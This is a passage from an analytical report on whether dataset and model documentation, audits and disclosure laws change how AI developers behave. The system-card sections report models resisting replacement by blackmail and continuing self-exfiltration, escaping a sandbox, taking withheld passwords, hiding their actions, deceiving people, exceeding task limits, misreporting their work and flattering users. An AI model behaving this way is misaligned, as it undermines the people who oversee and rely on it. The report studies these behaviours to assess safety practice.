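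An accurate account of where data came from can also leave out a problem. Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures, appeared roughly a decade before datasheets. Its makers took their labels from WordNet, a large database of English words. A datasheet could have stated this correctly but failed to mention that the labels included slurs if its author hadn't read through them.

Prabhu and Birhane did examine the labels, and found slurs and other offensive terms. Birhane writes in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), that this audit led to the dataset's withdrawal. She also recommends "dataset audit cards", so she doesn't see auditing as a replacement for documentation. Users would learn more from a card that records which tests somebody ran than from one that describes only how the makers collected the data.

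Other audits have led to repairs. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) describes how Crawford and Paglen found slurs and misogynistic terms among the labels for people in ImageNet, a very influential image dataset. ImageNet's makers then removed some of those categories. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the makers of OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text, set out to fix faults that a published review had found. For that review, 51 volunteers who between them spoke 70 languages checked whether OSCAR and four similar collections really contained the languages they listed. The review wasn't wholly independent, because some of OSCAR's makers helped write it.

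These cases don't show that audits usually work, because audits that find nothing, or that dataset makers ignore, attract much less attention. Audits can also come very late. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported abuse images in NudeNet, an image dataset that had been available to download since June 2019.

Outsiders can audit only the data they can get. LAION argues that its openness allowed Stanford to find the abuse images, and BookCorpus, C4 and Tiny Images were also available to the people who examined them. Most large AI companies keep their training data secret, so the absence of similar discoveries is poor evidence that their data are clean. For closed datasets, the makers' documentation may be all that outsiders see, and they can't check it.

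### What happens after a dataset is withdrawn

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't delete existing copies. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied about 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. The makers had withdrawn two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019. Researchers continued to use both, sometimes through datasets derived from them.

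A researcher who downloads one of these derived datasets may never visit the original page and so may not see a withdrawal notice there. The derived dataset may also have a new name and its own datasheet. Unless its makers add the withdrawal to that datasheet, users have no obvious reason to suspect a problem. Documentation could help if every derived dataset listed its sources and somebody regularly checked whether any of them had been withdrawn.

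LAION-5B had the same problem on a larger scale. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford urged anyone who had made training sets from it to delete them or have them cleaned. Owners can do the cleaning by comparing their copy with Re-LAION-5B, LAION's cleaned version, and deleting every link that version lacks. It leaves out tens of millions of links, most of them harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones lead to abuse images. But each owner has to decide to clean their copy, and LAION can't tell how many have.

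Models trained on the data are harder to fix, because deleting an image from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Stanford recommended that developers stop distributing such models where feasible. The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

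### Do recent datasets document harmful content?

Few datasets document their harmful content, at least among those that contain human voices. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 114 such datasets, including collections of speech and video. They drew up 143 questions in categories such as consent, privacy and harmful content. The questions on harmful content include whether the makers state what share of the data is harmful and how they identified it.

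The researchers counted a category as covered if the documentation answered even one of its questions. Even so, few datasets covered consent, privacy or harmful content. Licensing and ownership was the only ethical category that more than half covered, and naming a licence was enough to count. Dataset makers were much more likely to report how well a model performed on the data.

The amount of ethical information varied greatly with how the makers had collected the data. Datasets copied from the web in bulk had almost none beyond licensing, while those recorded directly from participants, or gathered from many volunteers or paid workers, had more. Recording a volunteer requires meeting or contacting that person, which raises questions about consent and payment that someone downloading a million videos can avoid. The better documentation may therefore reflect more careful data collection without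 having caused it.

This is a problem because bulk copying dominated among datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings. The makers of the largest collections, which are the hardest to inspect by hand, tended to say the least about what might be wrong with them. Very few datasets of any kind came with a process for deleting records or withdrawing the dataset, so users might not learn about problems found later.

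Hutiri and colleagues selected mostly datasets with more than ten citations, so less-cited ones might look worse. They also stress that a "yes" in their survey shows only that the document mentions a subject. LAION-5B's datasheet would get several "yes" answers for harmful content, because it describes which kinds LAION kept and how its software tagged them.

### Has a datasheet ever stopped or changed a dataset before release?

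There appears to be no published case of a team changing or abandoning a dataset because of a datasheet's questions. In the nearest example, again from LAION, an audit prompted the change. In 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset, and reported pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes. Schuhmann and colleagues write that these findings motivated them to improve the tags for inappropriate content in LAION-5B. LAION cited the same audit in its answer to the datasheet question about whether anyone had analysed the data's impact on the people in it.

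Documentation may have caught harmful data in cases that went unreported, since almost nothing would make them public. A team that abandons a dataset usually has nothing to publish. If a team deletes the worst images after reading a question about harm, its finished datasheet will describe the cleaner dataset and probably won't mention the earlier version. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, since admitting that they collected illegal or private material could lead to lawsuits.

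Even the people involved may not credit the datasheet. A developer might read its question about consent, raise it with a lawyer and drop the data on the lawyer's advice. Years later, colleagues would probably remember this as a legal decision. Some conferences now require datasheets, and if a developer avoids a risky source because they know they'll have to complete one, there will be no rejected dataset to remember.

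Successes are therefore much harder to see than failures, so the public record probably understates how useful datasheets are. But these hidden successes would have to come mainly from teams that ask the datasheet questions early and check the data before answering. The published documents contain little evidence that many teams do this.

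## Has documentation changed a decision to release a model?

Companies have delayed, restricted and cancelled models after worrying test results, but there appears to be no public case of a company doing so because of a system card. Companies usually publish the card with the model, after they have decided to release it. The card could still affect that decision, because staff know in advance that outsiders will read the results, but this effect is very hard to observe.

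### How a large AI company decides

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a language model from May 2025, describes the process. One team tests snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The team writes an internal report on the results, and a second team reviews and criticises it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then compare the findings with thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework, and decide how strict the model's safeguards must be. The company has to verify that those safeguards are in place before it releases the model.

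Comparing Opus 4 with the framework's thresholds affected how Anthropic released it. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier one. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, didn't get these safeguards. The card didn't affect the release, because the people who made the decision had the internal report, and Anthropic used the card to inform the public afterwards.

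Documentation deserves credit for a decision only if publication, or the prospect of it, altered what the company did. A model card can easily be credited with a change that testing caused. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives usable instructions for a cyberattack. If staff fix the model because the instructions are dangerous, the test changed the outcome. Documentation changed it if they would have released the model anyway but hold back because journalists will see the result, or if they release it and then withdraw it because of outside reaction to the card.

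These effects overlap, because a company may run a test partly to have something to publish. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic published a detailed assessment of misalignment. It is unclear from the card whether Anthropic would have done the same work only for internal use.

### Claude Opus 4 and the advice not to deploy it

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs, it tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised Anthropic against deploying it "either internally or externally".

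Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour. They blamed most of it on the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic restored a relevant dataset that it had accidentally left out of training, made other changes and concluded that it had largely solved the problem. It released the model on 22 May 2025 with a card that quoted Apollo's advice.

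Apollo's advice concerned a version of the model that Anthropic went on to change, so Anthropic didn't simply override it. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo on the final model. It inferred from its own tests of similar scenarios that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* makes a similar criticism. One severe fault can hide subtler ones, so a second outside test would have been almost as valuable as the first.

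The tests clearly changed this model, but it is uncertain how much Apollo contributed, because Anthropic had found the same fault itself. Nothing in the card suggests that the prospect of publication contributed to the change. But because Anthropic published the advice, outsiders could notice that Apollo hadn't retested the model.

The card also reports serious problems in the version Anthropic released. In one invented scenario, the model worked for a company and read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. If the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic started training against this very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release.

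Anthropic's reasons for going ahead were that the model rarely started such attempts, that company security could stop them and that it had found no sign of consistent harmful aims. Anthropic had also designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model no other way to avoid replacement. These are reasonable arguments, but Anthropic was judging its own product. It could evidently release the model without first fixing the faults it had to disclose.

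### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A month earlier, OpenAI had reversed a release that had no system card. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good and a small group of users liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

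By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI reversed the release because of outside reaction and its own monitoring, but people were reacting to the model itself rather than to its documentation.

OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, but it expected this update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance and said little in the release notes about what had changed. A system card probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have listed good results from tests that missed the problem. It might have made a difference if OpenAI had been required to include its testers' doubts, because the company would then have had to explain publicly why it was launching anyway.

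Critics did cite another published document, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the Model Spec. But OpenAI doesn't mention such criticism as a reason for its decision, and people could tell without reading the Model Spec that the model was flattering them.

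The episode led to more documentation. The blogger Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". Within days OpenAI published the longer account, which he praised, though it's unclear whether criticism prompted it. In that account, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to test for sycophancy and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates as well as major ones.

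### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it wasn't releasing to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz calls the model the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its maker initially withheld from the public altogether.

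The card didn't cause the restriction, which Anthropic attributes largely to the model's abilities in cybersecurity. Anthropic states in a footnote that the published framework didn't require the restriction either. Under the framework, the company had assessed the risks from known and new chemical or biological weapons, from misaligned models and from AI that speeds up research, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low.

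The framework arguably failed, because the most dangerous ability of Anthropic's most capable model fell outside the rules that governed its release. But the company may have meant the framework only for the most extreme catastrophes and dealt with cyberattacks separately. Either way, an outsider who had read the framework couldn't have predicted the decision.

The restriction was temporary. On 9 June, nine weeks after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it was now confident in its new safeguards. In the card, Anthropic had promised to use its findings when it released later models. It could have done so without publishing them, but publication let customers and competitors see what had worried the company.

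### Other releases that companies held back in 2026

In 2026, several more companies made release decisions after tests, security concerns or government pressure. In June, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the Trump administration had asked it to, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). In September, Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security experts to keep it away from hackers, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (eNCA, 2026).

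OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of a framework slowing a release. In August, the company said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, according to its account of the model's development.

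OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the date on its system card. By then it had concluded that the model did reach the critical level. It gave Astra first to a limited group of organisations, planned wider access within days, and reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company also disclosed that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, a problem it hadn't solved, even though it considered Astra its best-behaved model so far, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

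OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) states that one tested whether the model stayed within the limits of its task and the other whether it reported what it had done.

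The cancellation of GPT-6.1 may be the best candidate for a decision that changed because a developer expected to publish a model card. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had told customers that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. A card for GPT-6.1 would presumably have had to report a decline in this respect, which readers could have compared with the earlier claim. OpenAI might have been more inclined to cancel the model to avoid that embarrassment. But a model that exceeds its instructions and hides the fact is also a poor product, and OpenAI could have cancelled it for that reason alone.

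On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. The company's misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for such a capable model, and it wanted better monitoring and controls. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He published the decision and some of the reasons in an essay, before any model card existed. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted to put pressure on the rest of the industry by showing that responsible practices were possible. The publicity may have been one reason for the delay, or just a useful by-product.

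### What companies promise to explain

A safety framework could make release decisions easier to check by stating in advance which results would stop a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

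The most relevant gaps concern who decides and on what grounds. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say or could veto a release. None scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because words like "severe" had no measurable meaning. Several judged their risk relative to competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Some had also weakened their commitments without explaining why.

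These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry. But a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median, so more specific promises are evidently possible.

Anthropic has replaced its framework since then. According to the Mythos Preview card, the new version requires the company to publish risk reports regularly. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The framework doesn't require Anthropic to explain how it weighed the risk against revenue, competitors or a launch date, which someone trying to understand a release decision would want to know.

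The new version also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. A practical reason is that Anthropic's recent models pass many of the tests that once gave clear results. Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos Preview card that it relies increasingly on trends and its own staff's impressions. An overall judgement may be more accurate than a simple threshold, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has kept to it.

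### Models that only employees use

Before releasing a model, a company also has to decide whether to let its own staff use it. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had done such a review. About a dozen lines of testing found no sign of consistent harmful aims, and staff started using the model on 24 February 2026.

The review missed the worst behaviour. In a later test, staff asked an early version to escape from a closed-off computer system and notify a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Other early versions took passwords that Anthropic had withheld from them, and in rare cases hid what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. It admits it didn't know how risky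 those versions were when it first let staff use them.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. Its automated tests couldn't convincingly imitate long working sessions, only a small group had access during the review, and a 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for obvious faults. This explanation is useful to other companies planning similar reviews, but Anthropic published it six weeks after internal use began, in a card that accompanied a release to partners. If the company had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, it might not have published a card, and outsiders might never have learned that the review had missed anything.

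Cards for released models increasingly cover internal use. Both the GPT-6 Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) have a section on it. But GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled before release, and the public knows about its faults mainly from press reports.

California's law on advanced AI requires companies to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and submit summaries every quarter, and the European Union's code of practice asks companies to describe how they use their models. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), neither specifies which details of internal use a company should disclose or make public. The paper proposes that companies disclose what the models they use internally can do, which tasks the models perform and for how long without supervision, how the company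 has tested its safeguards, and who has access. Companies would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that disclosure would make companies follow safer practices. They cite auditing research, which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. That makes the idea plausible for AI companies, but an auditor can ask for records, while readers of a system card see only what the company has chosen to write.

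### Does publication discipline companies or justify their choices?

Documentation could discipline developers because people notice omissions. When Anthropic released Opus 4, Fortune (2025) contrasted its full safety report with the late or missing cards for which Google and OpenAI had recently been criticised. Companies also publish findings that embarrass them, such as Apollo's advice and the failed 24-hour review. A company that expects to disclose a fault has a reason to fix it first.

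That pressure has clear limits, since xAI released a model without a card in 2026 after publishing several. Candour can also attract criticism that secrecy avoids, because critics can only object to details they know about. The commenter who faulted Anthropic for not bringing Apollo back added that companies which neither admit the risks nor take reasonable precautions are "far worse", but a company that never hires an outside evaluator can't be faulted for not bringing one back.

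The more sceptical view is that a company decides to release a model for commercial reasons and then uses the card to defend the choice. The company selects the tests, interprets the results and writes the conclusion. When Anthropic reported serious faults in Opus 4, it also explained why each was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that a lot of material has to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but is exactly what a reader would expect. Such material could protect a company later without having influenced anyone beforehand.

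The fact that cards almost always favour release doesn't support the sceptical view, because cancelled models, like abandoned datasets, rarely get any public documentation.

Internal records would be much better evidence. If drafts and messages from before a release showed that staff fixed a fault or moved a launch date because the result was going to be public, they would demonstrate that the prospect of publication changed developers' behaviour. If they showed that executives set the date first and staff then looked for acceptable explanations, the sceptics would be right. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how companies make safety decisions and use models internally. METR and the other assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to do this, if their agreements cover such records and allow them to publish what they find.

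Companies could also state publicly, before testing begins, which results would stop a release. Outsiders could then check whether a company kept to its limits or changed them once the results came in. Researchers with access to both public and private test results could compare how much models improved between the first tests and release on measures the company planned to publish and on equally important ones it didn't. If the models improved more on the measures it planned to publish, publication would be the likely reason. The researchers would also need to check that the model really behaved better, because staff could have trained it just to do well on the published tests.

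Smaller updates might allow an experiment. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, which is too few for a trial at one company. Several companies could together choose at random which updates would get a public card and tell the teams in advance. If the teams expecting a card delayed or changed more updates than the other teams did, the prospect of publication would be the best explanation.

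## Do legal and conference requirements improve documentation or behaviour?

Requirements can increase documentation, especially when the organisation that sets them knows who has to comply and can easily check. There is much less evidence that they change how developers collect data or build models. The two outcomes need separate evidence because a company can publish a required statement without changing anything else, or change its conduct to avoid having to publish one.

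### What NeurIPS asks of dataset authors

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021. From the start, authors had to submit documentation of their dataset and details of its licence, hosting and maintenance. The conference recommended datasheets but accepted other formats. Authors answered a checklist that included an item on documentation and intended uses. In the appendix to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a paper on a collection of test images, the team answered "Yes" to this item and pointed to a complete datasheet.

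*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 dataset papers from the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track. It found datasheets for 48% of the papers from 2021, 62% of those from 2022 and 53% of those from 2023. The true shares may be higher, because the review covered only material submitted with the papers. Only 40% of the papers discussed ethics, potential harms or broader impacts. Of the 41 papers that used crowd workers to label data, 13 didn't name the recruitment site, so readers couldn't look into the workers' conditions.

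These datasets are still much better documented than most. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues found no licence for 36 of the 238 papers (15%), whereas about 72% of all datasets on Hugging Face had no machine-readable licence in 2024. But researchers who want others to cite their dataset have good reason to document it anyway, so the conference's rules may explain only part of the difference.

Data journals, which publish papers describing scientific datasets, offer a fairer comparison because academics write for both these journals and NeurIPS. According to *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024), 65% of 232 NeurIPS dataset papers discussed the limits on how far their data generalise, compared with 8% of papers in the journals. For social concerns, the figures were 58% and 12%. The differences are so large that the NeurIPS checklist probably contributed to them,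 but the two groups also differ in other ways. Machine-learning researchers expect others to train models on their data and have heard a lot about biased datasets, while a biologist describing soil samples may have no social concerns to report.

One study found no sign that dataset documentation improved as NeurIPS tightened its requirements. After 2021 the conference added rules on file formats, long-term preservation and metadata, the structured information that helps people and software find and use a dataset. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) graded 30 randomly chosen datasets from 2021 to 2023 on 18 aspects of their documentation. The median dataset met the minimum standard on 78% of these aspects in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. With only about ten datasets a year, the decline could be due to chance.

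All 30 datasets met the criteria for purpose and suitability for that purpose, which authors have to explain in any paper. None met the criterion for environmental footprint, because no team had measured it. Authors who documented consent tended to write only as much as the ethics checklist required. People completing a required form evidently treat its questions as the limit of what they need to say, like the practitioner in Heger and colleagues' study who expected to get by with minimal answers.

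### Required and optional fields in the same file

In 2025 NeurIPS began requiring authors to host their datasets in lasting public repositories and submit metadata in the Croissant format. Most complied. For *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) retrieved a Croissant file for 426 of 497 accepted papers (85.7%), and most of the other 71 appear not to have had a public dataset. NeurIPS reports in its review of the year, *From Art to Science in AI Evaluations*, that 11.9% of files initially lacked a licence and 4.9% lacked a description.

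Croissant also has an optional "responsible AI" extension, with fields for how the creators collected the data, possible biases and sensitive content. Authors filled in most of the required fields but few used the extension, even though both describe the same datasets in the same file. This is good evidence that requirements affect what people write down.

But the required fields were also easier to fill in. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate a Croissant file automatically when someone uploads a dataset, and most authors used such a site. Software can count columns and copy a licence, but a person has to describe the biases. The results from 2025 can't show how much of the difference came from the rule rather than the automation. Automated files also contain mistakes. When Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle for comparison, some of the resulting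 files labelled identification numbers as text or left out the data's structure altogether.

The 2026 rules provide a better test because they make a minimal set of the responsible AI fields compulsory. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), the track's chairs explain that the fields cover limitations, biases and intended use, and that reviewers will see a flag if the fields are missing. Authors can fill them in with an online editor and link to a section of their paper where necessary. Researchers could compare the 2025 and 2026 files to see how many authors now complete these fields, and whether their answers are specific to the dataset or could apply to any.

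A rise in completed fields still wouldn't show that the datasets are better. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that the checklists and datasheets of major conferences lack measurable criteria for data quality, which may allow poor datasets through. An author can describe a biased sample accurately and meet the requirement. Reviewers could object to the sample, but 11% of the 155 reviewers who answered a NeurIPS survey had judged only the paper, without looking at the data. The survey's more encouraging results are opinions. For example, 63% of authors thought the new rules were effective in improving quality standards. Only about 6% of the track's reviewers answered the survey.

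Some NeurIPS authors handled their data carefully. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues describe a team that planned to check its images by hand for faces and licence plates before publishing them, and another that kept only recordings whose licences allowed commercial use. For 20 papers, researchers vetted people who asked for access, in some cases because the data could help someone make deepfakes. Nobody has established whether these researchers would have done the same without the conference's rules.

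### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. An audit is narrower than a model card, but it also aims to give outsiders facts about how a system performs for different groups.

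The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure.

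For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits of automated hiring tools and notices about them, as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but the study can't show that these employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it has. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. It may send applicants the notice by email, which the law allows, or have posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance"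 for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but can't tell whether the others had to.

The law's definition of a covered tool makes the problem worse. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies use the same software to score applications, one that gives the score more weight than anything else needs an audit, but one that weighs the score and the interview equally doesn't. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the software, and applicants can't see how much weight the score gets. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

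The published audits may be a favourable selection. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market would score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Another employer had removed a report showing two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

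An employer with a bad result may have a financial reason to break this law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. If employers publish mainly good results, the public record will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### Did Local Law 144 change hiring?

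One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. This is a rare documented case of a disclosure requirement changing conduct. It isn't clear that applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the software may have been more or less biased than it was, and no law requires them to be audited.

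The law's supporters hoped that applicants would avoid biased tools and that employers would respond by choosing fairer ones. Applicants would first have to find the audits, but the students often couldn't find one within the 30 minutes, even after clicking through an average of 19 pages. None of the reports they found explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants who need a job may also apply regardless of the ratio.

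Employers continued to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports by early November 2024, compared with the 19 that Wright and colleagues found a month after the law took effect. The higher count may only reflect a more thorough search, and neither count measures whether the tools became fairer.

The city's enforcement was weak. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, depends on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. New York State's Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found one. The city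 had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, whether any are under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information. It must also cover synthetic data, meaning data that software has generated.

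The requirements became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" after opponents objected that the bill would expose trade secrets. Later versions let developers give the number of data points as a range, exempted some uses such as operating aircraft, and covered only generative AI.

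OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted statements by January 2026, when the law had just taken effect. OpenAI's short statement lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and paid trainers, and synthetic data. Google's is similarly brief, although it covers all the company's generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It acknowledges that the data "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic's is the most detailed. In it, the company tries to cover every item in the law, including how it acquired and processed its data.

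Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to prompt changes in how companies train their models. For example, an illustrator who wants to know whether Google used her drawings learns only that Google may have used copyrighted work, which isn't enough for her to request their removal or demand payment. A business choosing between the three companies would also find them hard to compare, because the law doesn't prescribe a common format.

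Even partial statements added something to the public record, because Anthropic and OpenAI had scored zero for the properties of their training data in the 2025 Transparency Index. Shen and colleagues judged the text of the statements and didn't compare the companies' behaviour before and after the law. A company might have dropped a doubtful source while compiling its list, and its statement wouldn't show that.

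xAI sued to block the law instead. According to Shen and colleagues, the company argues that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets and to speak against its will, in violation of the Fifth and First Amendments to the US Constitution. It also argues that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers, so that the real beneficiaries would be competitors. xAI has an obvious interest in winning, but its argument about consumers is close to the researchers' own criticism. The two sides would fix the problem in opposite ways, since xAI wants no disclosure and Shen and colleagues want disclosures that people can use.

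### Generic statements in company filings

Companies write in general terms even under much older disclosure laws. Those listed on American stock exchanges must regularly report important risks and events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often harm involving AI appears in these reports. They took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and could match 307 to 21 listed American companies. They then searched each company's main SEC filings from the following 12 months.

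| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely related to what had happened. The filings mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm for only 84 of the 278 incidents. For example, if a company's chatbot had given a teenager dangerous advice, a warning that chatbots can harm minors would match both, while a warning about chatbots and copyright would match only the technology. An investor could not learn from either warning that the incident had taken place.

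The low count probably isn't due to careless searching. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found nothing they had missed. One of the three legal cases could arguably move to the top row, which would make five specific disclosures rather than four. But the sample is uneven, because Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the incidents.

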